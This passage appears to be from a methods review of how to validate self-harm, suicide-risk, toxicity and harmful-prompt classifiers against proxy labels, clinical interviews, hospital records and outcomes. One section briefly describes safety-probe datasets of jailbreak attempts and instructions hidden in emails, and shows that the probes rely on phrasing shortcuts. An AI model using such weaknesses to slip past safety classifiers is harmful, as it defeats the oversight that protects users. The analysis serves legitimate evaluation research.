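Zhang and Ren report rates rather than counts, but only one set of small counts fits the rates for the logs. A recall of 35.96% is 32 out of 89, and a precision of 30.19% is 32 out of 106. The next table gives the recomputed counts, and its last column adds a hypothetical detector that never flags anything.

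| Recomputed counts, 20,000 log entries | Original detector | Repaired, three classes | Repaired, two classes | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 32 | 83 | 85 | 0 |
| Cases missed | 57 | 6 | 4 | 89 |
| False alarms | 74 | 18 | 28 | 0 |
| Total errors | 131 | 24 | 32 | 89 |

The detector that never flags misses all 89 cases, yet its accuracy is about 99.6%, higher than the original detector's 99.35%. Accuracy is therefore almost uninformative here. Recall is more informative, although with 89 cases its 95% confidence interval is still about 27% to 46%.

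Performance on ordinary log entries is probably worse than these figures suggest. Zhang and Ren kept only unanimous items and don't report how many they dropped, so the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous texts on which classifiers tend to fail. All five annotators recognised the 57 missed cases.

### Wrong labels or a new domain

Zhang and Ren attribute the failure to a change of domain. They suggest that text from language models differs from human text, and that people use chatbots for a much wider range of subjects than the two subreddits cover.

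To test the first idea, they ran the Reddit test posts through a paraphrasing model. Recall fell from 96.03% to 69.85%, while the false alarm rate rose only slightly, from 1.77% to 1.87%. They argue that paraphrasing preserved the meaning, because more than 98% of the pairs of original and paraphrased posts scored above 0.8 on an automatic similarity measure.

Their own examples cast doubt on this. In one, the writer of a r/SuicideWatch post curses a selfish society and describes being lonely and ignored. The paraphrase is less than half as long and omits the loneliness, yet its similarity score is 0.91. The detector flagged the original but not the paraphrase. The difference may be due to machine style, the shorter length or the missing content, and the test can't separate these. The original post also never says that the writer is considering suicide, so the label it got from the forum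 may have been wrong.

Another of their benchmarks gives little support to the idea that machine text is the main difficulty. It contains questions and answers that people submitted to an open-source AI project, and Zhang and Ren describe the answers as model responses. The original detector found 12.5% of the cases in the questions and 62.5% of those in the answers, the opposite of what we would expect if machine text were harder to classify. But the benchmark seems to contain only a handful of cases, and DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who describe the same detector in *OneShield*, say that users supplied the answers too.

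Both explanations leave out the labels. On Reddit, "self-harm" meant that a post came from r/SuicideWatch, whereas in the logs it meant that five people had recognised self-harm. Zhang and Ren define the target as content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which many r/SuicideWatch posts don't do. The labels, construct, subjects and writers all changed between the two tests, so the design can't show how much each contributed.

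The same five annotators could relabel the 4,000 Reddit test posts under the definition used for the logs, which would separate the effect of the labels from that of the domain with fairly little extra work. Since the texts stay the same, the drop from the forum-label score to the new score would show the effect of the labels. The remaining drop, from the relabelled Reddit posts to the logs, would show the effect of the domain. Reporting results separately for prompts and replies would show whether machine text is especially difficult to classify.

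### What the repair shows

To repair the detector, Zhang and Ren ran it on the logs, had people check the entries it flagged, and trained a new version with the false positives as a third class, "neutral", alongside the posts from the two subreddits. The new detector found 83 of the 89 cases and produced 18 false positives. A two-class version without the r/teenagers posts, which used the neutral log entries as its only negatives, did about as well. This suggests that the r/teenagers posts contributed little.

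It is easy to see why these negatives reduced false alarms, but not why recall rose from 36% to 93%. The reason may be that the positive class for the three-class detector also included confirmed self-harm entries from the logs, as DeLuca and colleagues report. Zhang and Ren, however, mention adding only the false positives. They also say the two-class detector's positives were all Reddit posts, and it still found 85 cases. If Zhang and Ren's description is complete, changing the negatives was enough to fix recall, and r/teenagers was a very poor choice of negative class.

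The training examples and the benchmark also came from the same logs, and neither paper describes a check for overlap. Even without exact duplicates, the benchmark is more like a random split than a held-out source. Zhang and Ren did test the repaired detectors on two outside datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Accuracy was high, but precision, recall and F1 were low.

The researchers attribute the repaired detector's low scores to flaws in the benchmarks, with some justification. ToxicChat, for example, applies a self-harm label to a prompt from a man who wants to encourage his wife to gain weight. But the scores would also be low if the detector had learned patterns specific to IBM's logs. The repair is good evidence that annotated examples from the setting where a detector is used improve its performance in that setting, but weak evidence that this detector now recognises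 self-harm elsewhere.

### Transfer between platforms

Researchers had seen similar losses before anyone used such classifiers with chatbots. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) tested depression classifiers trained on proxy labels from several social media platforms. Performance dropped substantially when they moved a classifier from one platform to another. They also identified confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate performance within a platform.

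Testing a classifier on data from another platform may change more than the platform. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, point out that three depression datasets, all from Reddit, differ in their subreddits, their time spans and how researchers identified depressed users. Moving between any two of them changes what the label means as well as the text.

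The same difficulty affects a more recent result. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (Pall and Yadav, 2026) trained classifiers on a Kaggle collection to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. The AUC was at least 0.98 on held-out posts from the same collection. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit comments and to about 0.60 on tweets, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

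But the Reddit and Twitter datasets had labels for emotions, not mental health. Pall and Yadav converted sadness to depression, fear to anxiety and anger to stress, so a classifier that doesn't label an angry comment about football as stress is marked wrong. The texts also differ in length, averaging 118 words in the Kaggle collection, 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. The study shows that these classifiers don't predict emotion labels on short texts, which is a much narrower finding than a failure to recognise depression on a new platform.

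Pall and Yadav also looked at which words most influenced the classifiers on each platform. For 14 of 16 combinations of classifier and category, two platforms shared none of their ten most influential words. This is consistent with the classifiers relying on vocabulary specific to each platform, although very short comments would contain different words anyway.

Further training on 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets raised the AUC by 0.216 on average. A small labelled sample from the new platform is valuable, but here the classifiers also learned the new definition of the labels from it.

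*StressRoBERTa* (2025) describes a language model that was further trained on Reddit posts about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and that detected stress on Twitter with an F1 of 82%. The paper concludes that the model learned patterns of stress rather than patterns specific to one platform. The result shows that training on Reddit posts is useful preparation for a Twitter classifier, but not that a finished Reddit classifier would work on Twitter unchanged.

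### Identity terms and dialect in toxicity classifiers

Researchers have studied shortcuts longest in toxicity classifiers, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early studies. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that a classifier can wrongly treat the name of an identity group as a sign of toxicity if the name appears disproportionately in abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

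Part of this problem lies in the labels. Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English already correlated with the toxicity labels people had assigned. The review also describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. An auditor who relabels a dataset with similar annotators may reproduce the error.

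Commercial moderation services still have related faults. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five of them and found that they frequently relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. Reliance on particular words explains two kinds of error they made. The services flagged too many replies that opposed hate speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and they missed hateful statements that contained no slur or group name.

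Achara and Chhabra compared how often four services flagged comments about different groups, and found the largest gaps for sexual orientation. Such gaps don't prove bias, because people may write more abusive comments about some groups than others. Achara and Chhabra partly adjusted for this by also comparing comments with a similar attitude towards the group.

Dialect needs a separate control. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that a popular toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English on average. Unless the two sets of texts have the same content, this figure combines the effect of dialect with the effect of subject matter.

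*Not Safe for All* (2026) has a better design for isolating dialect. The study tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than harmless prompts in Standard American English. To check whether the filter was reacting to any unusual spelling, the researchers added a comparable number of typos to prompts. They conclude that the typos do not explain the penalty. The penalty varied by dialect, and the gaps for Indian English were near zero.

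An auditor should also check that the classifier's output category applies to the test inputs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of three slurs as a harmful request, and nearly every derogatory use as well, so the flag didn't distinguish between the two. But the inputs were statements, and WildGuard's category is meant for requests. The result is a good reason not to use that flag to moderate posts, but it is weaker evidence of how WildGuard handles actual requests.

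### Source effects in harmful-prompt classifiers

Classifiers for harmful prompts often learn from harmful examples in some datasets and harmless examples in others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts in total. Of the 17 datasets left after merging two that were nearly the same, six contained only malicious texts, five only harmless ones, and six both. The malicious texts included harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and instructions hidden in emails or documents.

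Fomin trained probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations as input. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when he held out one dataset at a time. The drops for three other language models were 8 to 16.5 percentage points. On ordinary company emails, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the probe would have flagged about one harmless email in six.

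A separate classifier identified which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. The information needed for a shortcut was therefore easily available, but this doesn't show that the probes used it. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, so he doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the drop. Datasets with only one class can't fully explain the drop, because it averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, and none closed the gap.

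*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing what such probes learn. It also took its harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, and its probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from those datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%. On a harmful dataset that the probes had not seen, some probes recognised fewer than 1% of the prompts as harmful.

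Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". All the new prompts were harmless, so a good detector should not have flagged them. Finally, they paraphrased the harmless prompts. The table shows the results for AdvBench, one of the harmful datasets.

| Language model | Accuracy on original prompts | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
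|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged roughly three quarters of the harmless requests when the phrasing matched the harmful dataset, and far fewer once the phrasing changed. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused much of the difference. However, a language model also wrote the harmless training prompts in this experiment, so the paraphrases may have gone unflagged partly because they resembled those prompts, which would also be a source effect. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

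Commercial guardrails can have a similar design. DeLuca and colleagues describe a detector for inappropriate content whose positive examples are paragraphs from web pages that an IBM security product had put in categories such as sexual content. They kept only paragraphs that contained selected keywords, and took the negatives from news and academic writing. The adult-content version reached an F1 of 93.8% on a separate public dataset, which is better evidence than a score on a random split of the original data. But a classifier could learn from these examples that explicit vocabulary is inappropriate anywhere outside a newspaper or journal. Sex education pages and patients' questions to doctors would be a harder test.

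### Refusals and stock phrases

Researchers also use keywords to label chatbots' replies, for example by counting a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that". This can work well if the chatbot refuses in formulaic language, because the wording is then a close proxy for refusal.

Replies to people in crisis are likely to be harder to label with a list of refusal phrases, because "I'm sorry, I can't imagine how painful this is" could match the list and still begin a helpful answer. A chatbot can also refuse without any stock phrase, by changing the subject or giving only a phone number. Before reusing a phrase list, a researcher should check a few hundred replies from the new chatbot by hand, including some that contain none of the phrases.

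## Comparing the classifier with diagnoses, records and outcomes

Masking keywords or holding out a forum can expose a shortcut, but checking whether the people a classifier flags are actually ill or in danger requires a standard that doesn't depend on the text, such as an interview with the writer or a record of what happened to them later. Agreement with that standard is evidence of criterion validity. Mental health researchers mostly choose among four such standards.

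| Standard | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structured clinical interview | A clinician's findings from a fixed set of questions | Expensive, so samples are small |
| Validated questionnaire | A person's own answers about a recent period | People may misjudge or hide how they feel |
| Hospital record | What staff wrote down or coded during a visit | Misses people who never sought care and events that nobody coded |
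| Later attempt or death | An event in the months or years after the text | Rare, and care may prevent it |

Shani and Stade call the structured interview the gold standard. Where interviews aren't feasible, they recommend well-tested questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about symptoms of depression.

### Testing proxy labels on diagnosed patients

Shani and Stade base much of their criticism of proxy labels on one study that used clinical interviews. In that study, *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained three classifiers to detect schizophrenia from tweets, each with a different proxy label. The positive examples for the first were people who followed the Twitter account of an American schizophrenia charity. For the second, they were people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis.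 For the third, two psychiatrists read each such statement along with the ten posts before and after it, and kept only the people whose statements they judged genuine. The controls were Twitter users with similar activity who had not mentioned schizophrenia.

Ernala and colleagues also recruited 88 patients aged 15 to 35 from psychiatric departments and 55 healthy controls whom earlier studies had screened for psychiatric disorders. The patients' diagnoses were based on a structured interview. All participants donated their Facebook or Twitter archives. The researchers trained a fourth classifier on the archives of 80% of the participants and tested all four classifiers on those of the remaining 20 patients and 9 controls.

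The cross-validated AUC in the next table comes from repeatedly training on part of a dataset and testing on the rest, so it measures agreement with the same kind of label the classifier was trained on. The last two columns show the paper's rates as numbers of people.

| Training label | Labelled people / controls | Cross-validated AUC | AUC on the 29 people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Controls flagged (of 9) |
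|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the charity | 861 / 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Reports a diagnosis | 412 / 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Reports a diagnosis, checked by psychiatrists | 153 / 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 / 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

A developer who chose a classifier by its cross-validated score would have picked the worst of the four and rejected the best.

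An AUC below 0.5 means a classifier tends to score controls higher than patients. The 20 patients and 9 controls form 180 patient-control pairs, and the classifier trained on the charity's followers gave the patient the higher score in only about 36 of them. Reversing its scores would have produced an AUC of 0.80 on these 29 people, but nobody could have known to do that without their diagnoses.

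The words that most influenced this classifier help to explain the reversal. The classifier adds up a weight for each word or type of word, and a positive weight makes the label "schizophrenia" more likely.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| "mental health" | 1.87 |
| "help" | 1.63 |
| "illness" | 1.45 |
| "thanks" | 1.45 |
| "stigma" | 0.67 |
| "I'm" | −0.83 |

Three common swear words had weights between about −0.6 and −0.9, so they counted against a positive classification. These weights fit the way people write when they campaign about mental illness, work in the field or care for a relative, and such people are likely to follow a schizophrenia charity. Few of the patients wrote like that. The classifier missed one patient who swore a lot, and it flagged a healthy person who had joked about being mentally ill for using a phone in day mode. In the classifier trained on patients, "I'm" counted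 in favour of a diagnosis.

The psychiatrists' check improved the label, but the resulting classifier flagged 23 of the 29 people, including eight of the nine healthy ones. It had learned words such as "alone", "cry" and "die", which help identify people who write publicly about their illness, but it missed a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies. The psychiatrists could judge whether a statement sounded sincere, but they had never met the writer or seen the writer's medical history.

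### What 29 people can show

Most of these figures are imprecise because so few people were tested. Approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the sample sizes, are 0.01 to 0.39 for the charity label, 0.15 to 0.61 for self-reports, 0.28 to 0.74 for checked self-reports and 0.67 to 0.97 for clinical diagnoses. The classifier trained on the charity label did clearly worse than chance, but the apparent benefit of having psychiatrists check self-reports could easily be luck. The proxy classifiers had not trained on any of the 143 participants, so Ernala and colleagues could have tested them on all 143, which would have roughly halved the width of those classifiers' intervals.

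The paper also compares F1 scores, which are not much use here because two thirds of the test group were patients. Labeling everyone a patient would give an F1 of 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 of the classifier trained on patients.

A more serious problem is that the proxy classifiers learned from Twitter, while 99% of the posts by patients and healthy participants came from Facebook. As with IBM's self-harm detector, the labels and the type of text changed together. Ernala and colleagues argue that the two platforms were equivalent because average word meanings were similar, scoring 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy participants. But they treat a score of 0.907 between the charity's followers and the patients, on a closely related measure, as evidence of an important difference. The lower score of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that the platforms were equivalent.

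Differences in platform also help the classifier trained on patients. Of the patients, 83% donated Facebook data, compared with 58% of the healthy participants. A program that only recognised Facebook posts would therefore have an expected AUC of about 0.62 in this group. This is well below the classifier's 0.82, so platform differences may explain some of the result, but probably not all of it.

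The patients were also in treatment, mostly had private accounts and had agreed to take part in research. The study is strong evidence that a classifier trained on a charity's followers can fail badly on diagnosed patients, even when its cross-validated score is excellent. It doesn't show how many of the followers have schizophrenia. To measure that, researchers would have to interview a random sample of them. Isolating the platform's effect would take less work, because they could report separate results for the 15 patients and 23 healthy participants who donated Twitter data.

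### Coverage of obvious phrases

A classifier can agree well with an independent standard and still fail to recognise some of what it is meant to detect. Low and colleagues showed this with conversations from Crisis Text Line, where counsellors recorded the main issue, such as grief, bullying or suicide, immediately after each conversation. The researchers compared each method's output with these records and also tested each method on phrases that every clinician on a panel had given the top rating as typical of an issue. For example, "I'm a burden" is typical of feeling burdensome. A method with good content validity should recognise nearly all such phrases.

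| Method | Mean AUC against counsellors' records | Typical phrases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one typical phrase | 0.82 | 51% |
| Similarity to many typical phrases | 0.82 | 100% |
| General word counts, trained on 4,000 conversations | 0.82 | 77% |
| Gemma 2B, a small language model | 0.61 | 92% |

The first three methods have the same AUC, but one of them misses half of the obvious phrases and recognises only 16% of them for its worst issue. This can happen because an obvious phrase may be rare in real conversations, so missing it barely lowers a classifier's score in an ordinary test.

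The phrase test has to be used alongside an ordinary test because it contains no negative examples, so a classifier that flags everything scores 100%. Gemma 2B has a low AUC but high coverage, which may be partly because it flags text indiscriminately. The 100% in the second row is unsurprising because that method uses the same phrases it is tested on. Typical phrases are explicit by design, so a perfect score doesn't show that a classifier recognises hints.

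### Who decided that a texter was at imminent risk

In a second study, Low and colleagues tried to predict imminent suicide risk from 49 risk factors, including hopelessness, access to lethal means and feeling trapped. They measured how strongly each factor appeared in a conversation and added simple features such as the number of messages. The test set had 2,358 conversations, of which 206 (9%) were high risk.

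Low and colleagues counted a conversation as "high risk" if a supervisor at the service contacted the emergency services. A volunteer counsellor first asked about suicidal thoughts, then a plan, then access to means, and then whether the texter intended to act within 48 hours. If the counsellor considered the risk high, a supervisor judged whether the texter was in immediate danger and unable to calm down or agree on a safety plan. The supervisor could then contact the emergency services. The label doesn't depend on whether the texter later attempted suicide.

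The supervisor's decision is a useful standard for a tool that alerts supervisors earlier, and the first three quarters of a conversation predicted that decision about as well as the whole conversation did. The decision is weaker evidence about danger itself, because it was based on the same conversation that the classifier analysed. If the counsellor misunderstood a texter, a classifier that made the same mistake would count as correct.

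The choice of comparison group also affects which factors look important. The researchers defined the low-risk group as people who wanted to die but had no plan, means or time frame. Mentions of lethal means were the strongest predictor, with an importance score of 5,107, compared with 235 for active suicidal thoughts and planning. This ranking was largely to be expected, because both groups had suicidal thoughts but the low-risk group by definition lacked means. Mentions of police ranked fourth, possibly because the subject comes up when a counsellor is arranging help. The scores don't show whether a factor raises or lowers the predicted risk.

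Low and colleagues left out everyone in between, such as texters with a plan but no time frame and texters in serious danger whom the counsellor calmed. A real service has to classify these people too, and they are probably the hardest cases, so the reported performance is likely to be better than a supervisor would see in practice.

### What hospital records leave out

*Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines how the ScAN dataset turns hospital records into labels. Such records seem more objective than a counsellor's impression because they belong to an official system. ScAN covers 697 stays by 669 patients at a Boston hospital, with 12,759 clinical notes. Its developers marked passages about suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts.

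They found the patients by searching for diagnostic codes related to suicide and overdose, which hospitals use for billing. Garg and colleagues cite a primary care study that estimated such codes capture about 3% of cases of suicidal thoughts and 19% of suicide attempts. The figures may differ in hospitals, but a patient whose attempt nobody coded can't enter the dataset. Like a forum name, the code determines who can be a positive example before anyone reads the text.

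One trained annotator then labelled the notes, and a physician independently reviewed 330 of them, or 2.6%. Where they disagreed, the physician's label replaced the annotator's. Only one person labelled each of the remaining notes, more than 97% of the total, so nobody can calculate how consistent those labels are. Notes also contain only what a clinician learned and chose to write down. Garg and colleagues point to research showing that some clinicians phrase questions about suicide in ways that invite a denial, as in "You're not having any thoughts of suicide, are you?" If the patient says no, the record may contain a clear but false denial.

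ScAN's final labels apply to a whole hospital stay, so they don't show when things happened. Garg and colleagues used software to look for signs that a passage referred to the past, was negated or expressed uncertainty. Of the 897 passages that the annotator labelled as showing suicidal thoughts, 27.8% contained a reference to the past. Some of these may describe patients with a long history who were also suicidal during the stay. Others may concern thoughts from years earlier, which would be level 0 under a definition limited to the past month.

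The annotator could mark an attempt as "unsure" when a note left the patient's intent unclear, and did so for 2,237 passages. ScANER, a companion system from ScAN's developers, merged this category with "negative". Passages where the patient denied wanting to die, where the note didn't mention intent, or where the evidence was contradictory therefore all became examples of no suicide attempt. Developers can avoid this by keeping "unsure" as its own class, or at least report results for it separately.

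Garg and colleagues did not train a classifier, so the effect of these choices on performance is unknown. They predict that classifiers trained on such data will raise false alarms about old events and perform differently across types of note. The version in the workshop proceedings also reports that labelling patterns varied with patients' insurance status. The variation could reflect real differences between patients or differences in how staff document them.

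Even accurate hospital records may describe different things from what people write themselves. *Comparing Suicide Risk Insights derived from Clinical and Social Media data* (2020) used software to group risk factors in the notes of 123,703 outpatients and the posts of 2,180 users of r/SuicideWatch. Depressive feelings, psychological disorders and drug abuse were the most common in the notes, while gun ownership, self-harm and bullying were the most common in the posts. The patients had all been diagnosed with major depression or taken antidepressants, which helps to explain why depressive feelings ranked first in their notes. Bullying hardly appeared in the notes, so if an auditor used them to check a classifier that correctly detects bullying in posts, many of its correct results would look like mistakes.

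### Attempts and deaths as the standard

Using later suicide attempts and deaths as outcomes avoids the problem of interpreting a note, and these are the events that suicide prevention aims to reduce. Researchers have used them mostly to test models based on health records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Cohort studies, which follow a whole group of people, gave much less favourable results than case-control studies, which select people with and without the outcome.

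| Outcome and design | AUC | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 5% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 5% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 9% | 16% |

The precision figures are based on assumed one-year rates of 0.7% for death by suicide and 2.1% for self-harm. At these rates, 70 out of 10,000 people would die by suicide within a year. A model with the figures in the first row would flag about 528 people, including 32 of those 70, and miss the other 38.

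About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide each year, so almost every warning in that population would be false. Spittal and colleagues calculated precision for a model whose recall is ten times its false alarm rate, which is slightly better than the pooled results. Precision would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population. Among people treated in hospital for self-harm, it would be 17% for suicide and 66% for repeated self-harm. They conclude that these models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

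Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more optimistic. They reviewed 167 models, of which only 14 had been tested on new data. In those tests the median C index, a measure similar to AUC, was 0.81, about the same as for models in other areas of medicine. Five models also gave reasonably accurate estimates of absolute risk.

The two reviews disagree partly because they emphasise different uses. Low precision is a serious problem if a warning leads to compulsory admission, but a well-calibrated risk estimate of 6% may still help a clinician plan care. Both reviews found serious flaws in the research. Spittal and colleagues rated three of their 53 studies at low risk of bias, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every study that developed a model at high risk. Studies of adolescents also tend to report that models rank patients well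 by risk. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a pooled AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't show how many warnings would be false.

The review *Suicide risk assessment* summarises an analysis of 365 long-term studies, in which individual risk factors predicted suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. The review adds that clinicians don't rely on one or two factors, so the finding has limited relevance to how they assess patients.

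For a classifier that detects what a user has disclosed, these figures mainly show how hard it is to use death as a test. Most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so a classifier that recognised such thoughts perfectly would still have very low precision when tested against deaths. A death months later can also result from events after the conversation.

A shorter period fits a warning about immediate danger better, but it makes the outcome rarer. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, and 2.1% within four weeks. If a model's recall is 20 times its false alarm rate, its precision falls from 58% over a year to 30% over four weeks.

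Waiting for enough outcomes is slow. Seyedsalehi and colleagues cite a guideline that a validation study should include at least 100 people with the outcome. At a suicide rate of 0.01% a year, a chatbot company would have to follow a million users for a year to expect 100 suicides, and it would need some way to find out who had died. Researchers can do this more easily in countries with national registers. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* describes models for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, developed on Swedish registers and tested on Finnish ones. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) tested a Swedish model on 19 years of visits for self-harm at one English hospital (*External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*).

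Records of these events are incomplete too. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that diagnostic codes alone defined the outcome for 42% of models and validations, and that some studies measured the outcome with a lot of error. If a hospital codes a suicide attempt as an accident, a model's correct prediction of that attempt is counted as a false alarm.

### Why a prevented death counts against a correct warning

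Outcome data have a further problem once anyone acts on a classifier's warnings. Suppose a classifier flags a woman who would attempt suicide that night without help. A counsellor calls her, they agree on a safety plan, and she makes no attempt. Her record shows a warning but no attempt, which counts as a false positive.

The effect can be large. Suppose a service screens 100,000 people, 100 of whom would attempt suicide without help. The classifier flags 1,000 people, including 50 of the 100, and help prevents 40% of the attempts among those 50.

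| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Would attempt suicide without help | 50 | 50 |
| Attempt suicide after the flagged group gets help | 30 | 50 |

The classifier's precision is really 5% and its recall 50%, if the standard is what would have happened without help. The recorded outcomes give a precision of 3% and a recall of 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. In general, if true recall is r and help prevents a share e of attempts among flagged people, then

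recorded recall = r(1 − e) / (1 − re).

The classifier looks less accurate as the service gets better at helping the people it flags. If help prevented every attempt in the flagged group, recorded recall and precision would both be zero.

This concern is realistic, because some interventions do reduce repeated self-harm. Spittal and colleagues include psychological therapy, brief follow-up contact and safety planning among them. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that a set of models for predicting suicide death overestimated risk two- to fourfold among the patients with the highest scores. Effective care for these patients would produce this pattern, but so would a badly fitted model, and we can't tell the two apart from the outcomes alone.

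Training a new classifier on such outcomes makes the problem worse, because people who got help and survived become negative examples and the new version may learn not to flag people like them. Help also affects the labels in the Crisis Text Line data, where someone in great danger becomes a high-risk example only if the counsellor can't calm them down.

An auditor should therefore record who received help, what kind and when. Testing on records from before the classifier was in use removes the effect of its warnings, though ordinary care will still have prevented some attempts. Withholding help from people in danger to get cleaner data would be unethical. A service could instead run a randomised trial in which some branches use the classifier and others continue with their usual care. This would measure whether the warnings reduce attempts overall, without anyone deciding which individual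 warnings were correct. But attempts are rare, so the trial would need to be very large.

### Collecting questionnaires alongside the text

A questionnaire that people complete around the time they write avoids several of these difficulties. It measures their state before help can change it, doesn't require years of follow-up, and can include people who have never been to a hospital. Shani and Stade suggest pairing a proxy with an established clinical measure, even if only some participants complete it. A strong correlation in this group would be evidence for using the proxy in the rest. They call their approach "n+1", meaning that researchers who can't use the best measurement should still take one step beyond what they had planned. Garg and colleagues recommend adding patients' own questionnaires to datasets of clinical notes, and Ernala and colleagues recommend asking people to donate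 their social media data for research.

To check a chatbot classifier, an auditor could invite a sample of adult users to answer a validated questionnaire about suicidal thoughts right after a conversation. Because few users are at risk, the auditor should invite a larger share of those with high classifier scores, but also some with low scores, and weight the results as in re-annotation. Someone has to read the answers immediately and respond to anyone in danger.

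The PHQ-9's total score is a poor standard for a suicide classifier, because the questionnaire measures depression over the past two weeks and only one of its nine questions concerns thoughts of death or self-harm. Shani and Stade note that it also produces many false positives in specialist mental health clinics, because its developers designed it for primary care. Some depression questionnaires seem to measure general distress or anxiety as much as depression. An auditor can check for this by including a second questionnaire, such as one for anxiety. If a suicide classifier's scores correlate more strongly with the anxiety answers than with the answers about suicide, the classifier lacks discriminant validity.

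A model can also predict a questionnaire score without measuring what the questionnaire measures. Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues, in *From prediction to measurement*, point out that a model trained to predict depression scores will use anything in the text that correlates with the scores, including signs of the writer's gender, income or education. They compare this to adding "Are you a woman?" to a depression questionnaire, which would improve predictions because women receive the diagnosis more often, but wouldn't measure depression.

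One paper proposes checking whether a model trained on one kind of text still works on another. It used three datasets, with 1,181 people in total, to compare patients' accounts of their history, social media posts and answers to specific questions about mood. Models transferred well only when their training texts dealt specifically with symptoms of depression. The paper is a working draft and concerns depression, but its result suggests that asking people directly how they feel may produce better training data than collecting whatever they happen to post.

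The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on volunteers. People who agree to complete a questionnaire about suicide may be more open than those who refuse, and people who hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot may also hide them on the questionnaire. An auditor can find some differences between the groups by comparing the classifier's scores for people who accepted and declined the invitation, but this would not identify people whose hidden thoughts are missed by both the classifier and the questionnaire.

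## Using clinicians' judgement as the reference

A developer who can't collect questionnaires or wait for outcomes can use clinicians' judgement of the text as the reference standard. Clinicians know which signs matter, but here they have only the text, without the person's face, voice or history. An auditor should first check whether clinicians who independently read the same text reach the same judgement.

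### Measures of agreement

Two clinicians who rarely label a message "at risk" will agree on most messages even if they never flag the same one. Cohen's kappa therefore compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept using the labels at the same rates but ignored the text. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

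Suppose two clinicians each label 1,000 messages.

| | B: at risk | B: not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: at risk | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A: not at risk | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The two clinicians agree on 960 of the 1,000 messages, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.96. Each labels 4% of the messages "at risk", so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.04² + 0.96², or about 0.923, and kappa is about 0.48. If each had labelled half the messages "at risk" and they had still disagreed on only 40, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.92.

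Weighted kappa is for ordered levels, where confusing "low" with "high" is worse than confusing "low" with "moderate":

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

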